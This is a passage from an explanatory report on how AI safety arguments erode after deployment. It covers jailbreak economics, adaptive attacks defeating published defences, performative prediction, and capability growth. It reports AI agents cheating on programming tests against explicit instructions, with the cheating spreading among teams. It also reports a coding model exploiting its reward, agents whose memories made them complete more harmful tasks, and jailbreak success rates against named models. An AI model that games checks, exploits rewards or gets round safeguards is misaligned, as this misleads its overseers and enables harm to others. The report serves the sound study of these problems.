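The annual risk is proportional to a, the number of attempts, so the case is easy to adjust for growth in attempts. If attempts double every six months and nothing else changes, the risk triples in 6 × log₂ 3 ≈ 9.5 months. A developer who launched with the risk at a third of the threshold would exceed the threshold in the tenth month, even though the safeguards were as strong as at launch and no one had found a new jailbreak.

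Growth in attempts also uses up the two spare months. As a rough illustration, suppose the risk starts at a third of the threshold and, with a constant number of attempts, a jailbreak would raise it steadily to the threshold in three months. If attempts double every six months, a jailbreak on launch day leaves about two months before the risk reaches the threshold. A jailbreak three months after launch leaves about 38 days, and one after six months leaves about 18, which is less than the month the developer has allowed for a response.

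A published jailbreak may also attract people who would not otherwise have tried. In the model, nobody succeeds in under two weeks, so newcomers would add no risk during that time and a growing amount afterward. This is a reason to respond much faster than the original calculation requires.

The safety case is still better prepared than most for a worsening environment. The developer keeps the red team working throughout deployment, for months at a time, and has it monitor social media and black markets for new jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues expect safeguards to become less effective after launch because many more people can then look for ways around them, including people who mean no harm but share what they find.

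The number of attackers strongly affects how quickly they find a jailbreak. Suppose a professional finds one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours of work, and 1,000 amateurs, each a tenth as productive, each spend an hour a day looking for one. An amateur working alone would need about 27 years, but the whole group would do the equivalent of 100 professional hours of work a day and find a jailbreak every ten days.

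When more people search for ways around the safeguards, E(r) gets shorter, and a red team can measure the change by following what they publish. More attempts increase the value of a, which red-teaming can't detect. A developer who kept updating E(r) but left a at its launch value would have good evidence about the safeguards but an outdated estimate of the risk.

The safety case is simple to fix because it forecasts risk only one month ahead. Attempts that double every six months grow by 12% in a month. A developer who re-estimates *a* every month and adds 12% no longer has to assume that the number of attackers won't grow. If the growth continues, the developer will eventually have to improve the safeguards or reduce access, but will know this in advance. Estimating *a* in the first place is harder. The paper bases its estimate on the judgement of threat experts, and people planning an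 attack have good reason to hide their plans.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The cost curve comes from people who change their approach when an attack fails. Many published claims about safeguards come from an easier test, in which researchers run a fixed list of known attacks and count how many succeed. A low count supports the claim that a safeguard will keep working only if attackers stop inventing new attacks.

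In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the defences were against jailbreaks and others against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that a model reads for its user. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. For two of them, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to over 95% with adapted ones. Participants in an online contest of more than 500 people also recorded 265 successful attacks against one of those two defences and 178 against the other.

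These rates don't measure how often attacks succeed against commercial products. The researchers gave themselves ample computing power because they were testing whether each defence could hold at all, not how much computing power it would take to break it. They also tested each defence alone, while large AI companies combine several. But the results do show that the original 1% applied only to one list of attacks, and that such a figure can't be used in a safety case for attackers who have seen the defence.

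Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested how well defences held up as an attacker learned. They put three secrets in a model's instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them, making ten attempts per round and adjusting to the replies. They tested eight defended configurations and one with no defence. After 25 rounds, the undefended model had revealed everything, and none of the others had failed completely. In longer runs, five of the defences suffered a critical leak, in rounds 39, 49, 84, 247 and 277. Each time, severity jumped from near zero within a single round. A test that ended after 200 rounds would have recorded only minor leaks for the last two to fail. As in the quiet period after a software release, the early rounds were calm because the attacker had not yet found an attack that worked.

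The two configurations with output filtering, in which separate program code checks replies before the user sees them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, while every other configuration leaked. When the researchers combined all the defences except the filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks caused a leak, though none scored above a tenth of the maximum severity.

Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for Swept AI, a company that sells tools for verifying such defences, conclude that developers should enforce security in program code rather than rely on the model. This is sensible, since attackers can't change a fixed rule by persuasion. But the experiment favoured the filter, which blocked replies containing text from the hidden instructions. The scoring also detected leaks by matching text, so a leak that got past the filter could easily have gone uncounted. The result is also hard to apply to misuse,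 because the sentences that would help someone build a weapon, unlike a set of three secrets, are too numerous to list. A filter against misuse therefore has to judge meaning, which usually takes another AI model, and attackers can adapt to that model too.

Fixed tests remain useful for comparing models. The safety index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), launched on 1 December, includes a test of whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques.

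### Evidence that safeguards are getting stronger

Safeguards have become harder to break, even for experts who adapt their attacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known universal jailbreak against the earlier system. Breaking the later one took a new jailbreak and more than seven hours of expert work, about 40 times as long. The institute credits extra layers of safeguards and companies' efforts to find and fix jailbreaks quickly, but it has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

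The 40-fold rise in six months should not be extrapolated, because it compares two systems in one of the best-defended domains, and the 10 minutes measure how long it took to look up an existing attack. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a 2025 talk, Xander Davies of the institute gave figures of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Better models do not automatically have better safeguards. Across the models in a public attack contest, general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them, so a forecast of stronger safeguards is partly a forecast of company spending.

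Automation can also make expert hours a poor guide to the cost of an attack. The UK AI Security Institute ran an automated adaptive attack on Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's filters and one of the hardest public safeguard systems to break. The attack cost about $330 and used 660,000 queries. It raised the average score on harmful questions from 0% to 25.5%, and basic additional prompting raised the score to 68%. The $330 excludes the work of inventing the method, and a company that monitors accounts would have a fair chance of noticing 660,000 queries.

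In July 2026, FAR.AI, a research non-profit, estimated how much it costs to break AI models' safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined publicly known techniques into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 at random and 500 with an expert's guidance. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The lower bound on cost for the two models whose safeguards held is from FAR.AI's own summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

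| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for ranking models than for predicting what an attack would cost someone without them. The figures are also sensitive to the attacker's skill, as the expert's results show. For Grok 4.5, the share of attacks that were universal rose from 6% to 77%.

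A new version of a model can also have weaker safeguards than the last. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, the number of expert-guided universal jailbreaks fell from 10 to 0 in biology but stayed about the same or rose in the other four domains. A developer who reported only the biology result would mislead readers about the trend.

The zeros in the table are records without failures, so the bound from the discussion of service histories applies to them. If 1,000 random attacks include no universal jailbreak, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks are universal. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so as many as 300,000 combinations could still be universal jailbreaks.

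That estimate covers only attacks fixed in advance. Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, calls the test deliberately easier than it could be because it leaves out attackers who adjust after each refusal. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, somebody has already found a universal jailbreak that gets help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that withstood the test.

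Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) describes covert tests that the US Government Accountability Office ran in spring 2026, with a narrower aim than FAR.AI's. The office obtained a feasible plan from each of the four platforms in under 12 hours, for either a bombing or an attack on the electricity grid. This is consistent with FAR.AI's results, because one plan is far less than a technique that works on three-quarters of all requests in a domain, and the companies may have changed their models between the two tests. But one plan is enough for some kinds of harm, so a safety case for those harms can't rely on the absence of universal jailbreaks.

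Newer models have measurable failure rates too. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by an AI security company, listed the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons help, it was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, which also had a 6.2% rate for biological weapons. If attempts were independent, an attacker seeking chemical help would have an even chance of success after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second. An attacker who learns from refusals should need fewer, while one who keeps repeating a bad idea may never succeed. If a company bans accounts after a handful of suspicious requests, 50 tries become much harder to make than 12. This added difficulty may matter more to the risk than the fourfold difference between the percentages, which do not reflect it.

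### Models that anyone can download

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run a copy. The developers can't repair those copies, and users can switch off any filters that come with them. Davies found that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in May 2026. The model refused every direct harmful request. Three kinds of attack, which took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes, then succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain. The quickest used an unmodified jailbreak published for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2.

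A test of another Chinese model six months later had similar results. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests when asked directly and up to 99.4% under attack. If tested only with direct requests, either model would look as safe as the best-defended models.

An attacker who moves to a less protected model may have to accept a less capable one. According to NIST, American and British government testers found that the safeguards of Kimi K3, a related model, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. However, it completed an average of only 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The UK AI Security Institute sees the main value of strong safeguards in this kind of gap. It expects them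 to delay the point at which a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available, giving others time to prepare, but not to prevent all misuse.

Weakly protected models also create a problem for the uplift calculation, because uplift is measured against a world without the developer's own assistant. If that world contains an equally capable rival that anyone can jailbreak for $58, an attacker could use the rival instead, so the assistant's uplift is close to zero however weak its safeguards are. Two companies with equally poor safeguards could each cite the other's model and stay below the threshold. Total risk could then grow year after year while every safety case remained valid. A regulator would need to assess total risk as well as uplift.

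### Cost, numbers and lifetime

Nearly all of these measurements cover how hard an attack is, or the closely related chance that one attempt works. The harm also depends on how many people attack and how long a known attack keeps working. Readers can easily mistake evidence that attacks are harder for evidence that fewer people attack and that known attacks stop working sooner.

They are connected because only the person who finds a jailbreak pays for the search. For example, finding one might cost $14,000, and if the finder publishes it, 10 new people a day might start using it until it stops working.

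| The jailbreak keeps working for | People who use it | Search cost per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 10 | $1,400 |
| 30 days | 300 | $47 |
| 3 years | About 11,000 | $1.30 |

The first row resembles the hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues, who updates the model and its filters every 24 hours using newly discovered jailbreaks. The last row resembles an open-weight model, since copies with the old weakness stay in circulation. The same hard-to-find weakness is a minor incident in the first case but remains available for anyone to exploit in the last.

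A company that runs its model on its own servers can repair it for every user at once, an advantage over most software makers. But there is little evidence on how long jailbreaks keep working. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them because they expected companies to have patched the exact versions in wide circulation. The underlying techniques still worked against two of the four models, so a patch may block one wording but leave the method usable. The DeepSeek jailbreak still worked after a change of model, with the same wording.

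There is even less evidence on the number of attackers. AI Frontiers reports that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks, which shows that some attackers exist but not how their number is changing. None of the tests described here counts attackers, and a growth rate such as one doubling every six months is only an assumption for checking how much growth a safety case can withstand.

Stronger safeguards can offset more growth in attempted attacks if attackers don't share jailbreaks. Suppose everyone has to find a jailbreak alone, and only one in 40 of the people who would spend 10 minutes on it would spend seven hours. Increasing the time needed from 10 minutes to seven hours, an increase like the one the UK AI Security Institute measured, would then cut the number of successful attackers to a fortieth. If attempts doubled every six months, that number would return to its original level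 in about 32 months. But if the first person to succeed publishes the jailbreak, everyone else again needs only 10 minutes, and the protection lasts only if the company fixes the weakness before many people have used it.

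## How deployment changes the environment of the deployed system

Attackers change their behaviour to defeat a system, but people who mean no harm also behave differently once it is in use. Drivers follow a traffic app's recommended route and jam it. A bank that expects a customer to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely. Data collected before the launch then describe conditions that no longer exist.

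### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, put this problem into mathematical form. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Write θ for a model's settings, the numbers that training adjusts, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises once model θ is in use. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on a data point z, its performative risk is

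PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ)

Changing the model therefore changes both the predictions and the data. Ordinary training ignores the second effect. A developer who sees that the data have shifted usually retrains on the new data, deploys the result, and repeats:

θ_(t+1) = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) over data from D(θ_t)

A model is at a stable point if retraining it on the data it produces returns the same model, because it is already the best one for that data. A model is at an optimal point if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's risk on the data that it would itself produce.

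Sensitivity, ε, measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If two models' settings differ by one unit, their data differ by at most ε units. The distance between two sets of data is the smallest average distance the points would have to move to turn one set into the other.

Whether retraining settles also depends on the loss. Its smoothness, β, caps how fast its slope can change as the data or the settings change, and its curvature, γ, is the least amount by which it curves upwards. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining approaches a single stable point from any start if

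ε × β / γ < 1

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most this number.

### Whether retraining settles

In one example, the model predicts a single number, and the outcome is always 1 + eθ, where θ is the last prediction. With squared error as the loss, β equals γ, so the condition is e < 1. The best prediction for the latest data is the latest outcome, so each retraining changes the prediction from θ to 1 + eθ. Starting from 0, the predictions are 0, 1, 1 + e, 1 + e + e², and so on.

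| Retraining | e = 0.5 | e = 0.9 | e = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 3rd | 1.75 | 2.71 | 3.31 |
| 4th | 1.88 | 3.44 | 4.64 |
| 20th | 2.00 | 8.78 | 57.3 |
| Settles at | 2 | 10 | Never |

The prediction comes within 10% of its final value after four rounds when e = 0.5 and after 22 rounds when e = 0.9. When e = 1.1, there is still a stable point at −10, but if a model starts anywhere else, its distance from that point grows by 10% each round.

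"The system will settle after a few updates" is therefore a claim about e, which a developer can measure. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that two successive updates are enough to measure e in models of this kind, because each change in the prediction is e times the one before. In the right-hand column, the prediction rises by 1.1 and then by 1.21, so e is 1.1. The predictions themselves are a poor guide, since the last two columns look much alike for the first three rounds.

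The measurement works only if nothing else changes. Suppose e is 1.1, but the constant part of the outcome falls from 1 to 0.9 and then to 0.7 for unrelated reasons. The predictions are then 1, 2 and 2.9, and the ratio of the second change to the first is 0.9. A developer would conclude that the system is about to settle, but the temporary fall in the constant part has hidden a feedback loop that will never settle. Hardt warns that the ratio no longer isolates the feedback when the environment also changes on its own.

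Retraining more often doesn't help when e is above 1, because retraining moves the data. The company with the debate-trained research agent, discussed earlier, could keep up with faster drift by retraining more often, but if its updates caused the drift, retraining more often would speed it up.

A system that fails the condition is not guaranteed to settle, but it still may. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a bank that scores loan applicants, using records of 18,357 people. The simulated applicants could adjust three of their ten characteristics, such as the number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and failed to settle when they responded strongly. A variant that adjusted the model by one small step per round also settled under weak responses, although none of the tested values met the condition for that variant.

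### What the 2026 papers add

Many real systems don't meet the condition, because sensitivity is infinite wherever a small change in a prediction triggers a different decision. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. In data from Wisconsin, the likelihood of graduating jumps at the cutoff. In the simplest version of this problem, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most 0.5 and 0 if it is higher. If the model is retrained on the latest outcome, its prediction alternates between 0 and 1 forever, and no stable point exists.

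Even where a stable point exists, there may be no practical way to find it. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that once ε × β / γ is slightly above 1, finding a stable point is in general as hard as a class of problems with no known fast algorithm.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the developer choose at random among several models. If an online learning algorithm has vanishing average regret against the best single model (the easier of the two standards discussed earlier), then a random mixture of all the models it has produced is stable on average, however people respond. This means that no single model would have done better on the data that the mixture generated.

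In the cutoff example, training on all past outcomes instead of the latest one gives the predictions 0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57 and so on. The average squared error approaches 0.25, the lowest any fixed prediction can achieve when half the outcomes are 0 and half are 1. But the outcomes still alternate forever. The theorem holds even if the environment never grows calmer, so a developer can't use it to show that the environment will.

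Reaching stability this way can take many deployments. For general convex losses, the guaranteed error after T deployments shrinks as 1/√T, so an error of 0.001 takes about a million deployments, ignoring constants. A large platform may deploy a few dozen times a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number to roughly d × log(1/error), where d is the number of settings in the model. For a model with 10 settings, that is about 70 deployments for the same error. This is a large improvement for something like a credit score, but of little use for a neural network with billions of settings. The paper also shows that when ε × β / γ is at most 1, the developer can average the settings of the mixture of models the method finds to get one stable model.

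Hardt makes retraining settle under strong feedback by adding a penalty for large predictions. With e = 1.1 and a penalty weighted equally with the squared error, each new prediction is half what it would otherwise be, and the sequence settles at 1.11. The outcome is then 2.22, twice the prediction. Doubling the published prediction wouldn't correct this, because the outcome would rise to 3.44. Hardt acknowledges that such methods recover the ranking of alternatives but not their absolute values. A ranking is enough for a video site that has to put the better video first, but not for a hospital that treats every patient whose predicted risk is above 5%.

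He applies the same reasoning to language models that train partly on text from earlier models. If a fixed share of each round's data is human text, the difference between the model and the human text shrinks by that share every round. With 10% human text, 12% of the initial difference is left after 20 rounds. If the human share starts at 10% and halves every round, about 81% of the difference never goes away. The difference shrinks to zero only if the human shares add up to infinity, whereas a system could survive forever only if the corresponding sum was finite.

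Keeping all the old data slows the process. If a tenth of each round's additions is human text, halving the difference takes about 1,000 times as many rounds. These results assume unlimited data and perfect training in each round, so they leave out the gradual loss of rare material that other researchers have found in models trained on finite samples of their own output. They also assume the human text stays the same, which may not hold if people start to write like the models they use.

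### Why a stable point may be unsafe

A model is stable when retraining no longer changes it, however much harm it causes. Suppose a customer defaults 10% of the time at the ordinary interest rate and 20% of the time at a high one, and the bank charges the high rate to anyone with a predicted risk above 15%. A model that predicts 20% is right because its prediction leads the bank to charge the high rate, and a model that predicts 10% is also right because the bank then charges the ordinary rate. Both models are stable, but the first causes twice as many defaults, and the bank would never discover the mistake from its data.

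Weak feedback helps keep stable points close to optimal ones. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the two lie within 2Lε/γ of each other, where L is how fast the loss can change with the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that this bound can be too large to be informative, and that retraining can even settle at the worst possible point.

The example can be read as a company investing an amount θ in a service. Demand is then 0.75 × θ, and profit is θ × demand − θ²/2. If the company invests 10, demand is 7.5 and profit is 25. An analyst who treats demand as fixed at 7.5 finds that investing 7.5 would raise profit to 28.1. The company does so, but demand falls to 5.6 and profit to 14.1. The analyst, now treating demand as fixed at 5.6, recommends investing 5.6. Each recommendation looks like an improvement given the latest data, but the company ends with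 no investment, no customers and no profit. The condition for settling holds throughout, since ε × β / γ is 0.75.

If an error rate levels off after several updates, a safety team has evidence that the feedback loop between the model and its environment has stabilized. To learn whether the stable state is acceptable, the team has to measure harm directly and sometimes try a different model on part of the population.

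### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

When AI agents work in teams, each agent's output is part of the others' environment. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to study how this affects reward hacking (cheating on a task to pass an automated check). Each agent got a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code around the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

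When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The agents who saw cheats might have cheated anyway, perhaps because their problem was more tempting to cheat on, so the stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid planted the record of earlier submissions himself and varied how many accepted cheats it contained.

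| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

The 44% in the first row is far above the 7% for agents working alone. Vaid traced a similar gap in an earlier experiment to one sentence telling teams that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. Of the agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated when given that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not given it.

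A low rate of cheating in solo tests is little assurance that a team of agents won't cheat. If each of 16 agents independently has a 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is 69%. If an automated check accepts the first cheat, the other agents are exposed to it and no longer have to find the method themselves, as with a published jailbreak.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated, so catching cheats helped less than one might expect. A warning from an honest agent worked much better if it came early. 20% of warned agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the cheat had passed, compared with 82% when it marked the cheat as accepted.

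Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. The share was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When the honest agents he had planted posted warnings, the share after three rounds was 12%.

The cheating stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. About four-fifths of the agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results show that contagion can happen among standard models with fixed weights, but not how often it happens in companies that use teams of agents.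 Vaid recommends testing agents with other agents' graded work in view and marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which takes little effort however common contagion is.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

An agent can also change its own later environment by keeping notes. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave agents a memory of how they had completed earlier tasks, all harmless, and then tested them on harmful ones. The models' weights stayed the same. The share of harmful tasks that succeeded rose for all seven models on all three tests. On one test of web tasks, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

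Longer instructions without the memories barely changed the rates, so the content of the memories was responsible. Zhao and colleagues explain that an agent learns how to proceed from a record of completed tasks, but the record contains no examples of when to stop. Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

When agents added to their memory as they worked, the harmful success rate climbed early and then levelled off, though in runs of more than 800 steps safety kept declining. No model returned to its original rate, so an operator who expected the early decline in safety to correct itself would have been wrong for every model tested. The models are now old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

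*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) found that agents that rewrite their own stored instructions could improve on average while a few got much worse. Checking updates before saving them cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but also blocked 16.5% of the improvements.

### Models that keep learning in use

Most evaluations of AI models rely on the weights staying fixed after the test. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a deployed frontier model's weights are frozen, and that a chatbot that remembers its user does so by looking up stored notes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) considers what would happen if the weights changed during use. An evaluation would then describe an earlier version of the model, not the one people were using.

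The analysis illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. In one scenario, it picks up hacking skills from legitimate security researchers. In another, it learns that people who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, so it refuses less. In a third, it learns to recognize tests and behaves more cautiously in them. The analysis presents no measurements of these scenarios. According to the analysis, continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was still fairly far off.

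Within months, Cursor, which makes AI coding software, described a milder case in which it retrains its model Composer on live user interactions and can produce a new version every five hours. Daily Dose of Data Science dates this account to March 2026 and reports that Cursor tests each version before releasing it. Composer's weights therefore change in steps, with a check at each step, while CodeBot changes continuously. But at that pace, an outside evaluation that takes a week could be more than 30 versions out of date by the time it finishes.

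Cursor has also seen Composer exploit its reward. According to daily.dev, the model learned to issue broken commands that let it avoid a penalty, and to ask needless questions instead of making edits that users might reject. These observations support the mechanism behind the refusal scenario, in which a model that learns from users' reactions finds unintended ways to get good ones. They are not evidence that Composer's refusals weakened or that the model learned to recognize tests.

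The Oxford analysis points out that continuous testing would itself affect a model that learns from everything it encounters, because the model would also learn from the tests. Among other measures, it proposes a limit on how far a model may drift from its evaluated state before it must be evaluated again. Deciding what to measure is difficult. A limit on changes to the weights would have missed everything that Vaid and Zhao and colleagues found, because no weights changed in their experiments.

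The analysis treats memory as the easier case because an operator can delete a harmful document. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, every memory came from a harmless task, so there was no harmful document to delete. To detect drift caused by such memories, an evaluator would have to test the agent with the memory it had built up in use, rather than a fresh copy of the model.

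## How growing AI capability outdates a safety argument

A model with frozen weights and no memory doesn't change in use, but people can still learn to get more out of it. Its developer is probably also building a stronger one. Both weaken the inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause the harm.

### The inability argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an early version of the inability argument for cyberattacks. They chose inability because it was the simplest and best understood reason to expect a model won't do something, and because developers already relied on it, often implicitly. The argument needs no safeguards because, as Buhl and colleagues put it in their own sketch, the system can't cause serious harm "even if it attempts to".

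The template reduces this broad claim to a test score in steps. The developer describes ways the model could cause harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target, and tests at least the easiest. In the template's example, a technical non-expert uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure, and the model must not raise that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The developer then chooses exercises to stand in for the real attack, such as breaking into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. A score below an apprentice's supports the claim of inability, provided the testers got the model to perform at its best.

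That proviso depends on elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full capability with better prompts, tools or training. For harms that involve sophisticated attackers, Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving elicitation until further effort brings little gain, and to watch public leaderboards for new techniques. They concede that some people keep their improvements secret, and that a state may own training data the testers lack, such as a private database of software flaws. They therefore propose setting the threshold low enough that a model could perform somewhat better in the real world than in testing and still not be dangerous.

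Under the template, the developer also watches for new kinds of attack after launch, revises the safety case when the threats change, and keeps an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. Goemans and colleagues warn that harm may occur before the developer can respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut down a product.

Two years later, developers of the leading models can no longer make the template's central claim about cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute reports that models have started completing expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. Developers can still make inability arguments for weaker models and for other harms. Goemans and colleagues also regarded autonomous attacks by AI systems as speculative. The institute now tests whether models can carry out such attacks on simulated networks, including one that it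 estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete.

### How a model gains ability without retraining

Better elicitation alone can greatly increase what a model can do. A Lyptus Research study, described by The Decoder, measured models' time horizons for hacking. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes with a given reliability. GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and 10.5 hours with ten million. Hacking horizons have doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so the larger budget had the same effect as about ten months of progress. A safety case that relied on the smaller budget would have understated the model's time horizon by a factor of more than three on the day it was written.

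New tools have a similar effect. A model that a developer tested in a chat window may later get a web browser, a place to run code, or a program that breaks long jobs into steps. A developer that adds these tools can repeat the tests first, but outsiders can also build them, and the developer may never hear about it.

Wider access increases the number of attempts and therefore the risk, as in the uplift calculation for safeguards. The template's threshold is based on skill, so it would not account for the additional attempts. Goemans and colleagues recognized this gap and proposed further research on how AI might enable larger or more frequent attacks.

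A stronger model in an attacker's hands can make a weaker one more dangerous. The attacker might use the stronger model to plan an operation and thousands of cheap copies of the weaker one for the routine steps, or have the stronger model write better tools for the weaker one. Tests of the weaker model alone would miss both possibilities. But a stronger model can also reduce the risk from the weaker one, since an attacker with unrestricted access to the stronger model may have no use for the weaker one.

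### Working out a margin

A conservative threshold leaves a margin, and if capability grows at a steady rate, that margin can be converted into time:

margin = doubling time × log₂ [danger level / (today's level × gain from new tools)]

Suppose capability doubles every eight months and the danger level is four times today's capability. The safety margin is then two doublings, or 16 months. If new tools double what the released model can do, only one doubling is left, or eight months.

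| Gain from tools and elicitation | Doubling every 8 months | Every 5.7 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| 2 times | 8 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 3.4 times, as with GPT-5.3 Codex | 2 months | 6 weeks | 1 month |

These margins apply to the developer's whole line of models, since each new model can use the same tools. The released model, with tools that double its performance, stays at half the danger level however much time passes, unless people find a way to double the performance of the same weights again. A safety case for one model therefore needs a forecast of how much more performance people will elicit from it. If the case also covers the model's successors, it needs a forecast of the developer's own research.

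### Testing intervals and alert thresholds

Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming for Gemini 2.5 Pro also covers the model's immediate successors for four months. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the model card (a developer's published description of a model) describes an alert threshold, set below the danger level, that is meant to cover the time between tests. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next regular test will stay under the danger level.

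Relying on an alert threshold below the danger level is reasonable if the gap between them exceeds the growth that can happen between tests. With a test every four months and a doubling time of eight months, capability grows by a factor of 1.41 between tests. Better tools might double it again, for a total factor of 2.83, so the threshold must be no higher than 35% of the danger level. If the doubling time falls to four months, the threshold must drop to 25%. Allowing two more months to run the tests and act on them lowers it to 18%. A company that kept the 35% threshold while its research sped up this much would still be following its procedure, but a model could pass the danger level before the next test.

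The reviewers find no justification for the four-month limit, and they also describe a deeper problem. The case relies on the model lacking stealth and situational awareness (roughly, an understanding of what it is and what circumstances it is in). But situational awareness helps an agent work without supervision, stealth draws on planning and creativity, and deception requires understanding what others believe, which is useful even in a chatbot. So in the months between tests, the developer will be working to add many of the abilities whose absence the case relies on. The reviewers recommend that the case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

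They don't show that any Gemini model crossed the danger level within four months, and the limit may have been adequate. But a developer can forecast its own models better than it can forecast what strangers will do, because it knows when its next training run will finish and what the run is for. This makes the lack of a stated reason harder to excuse.

Four months is also a short time for an outside review. The six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months, which would leave only one month before a four-month case expired. If all six had worked full-time, the same work would have taken about three weeks.

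### How fast capability is growing

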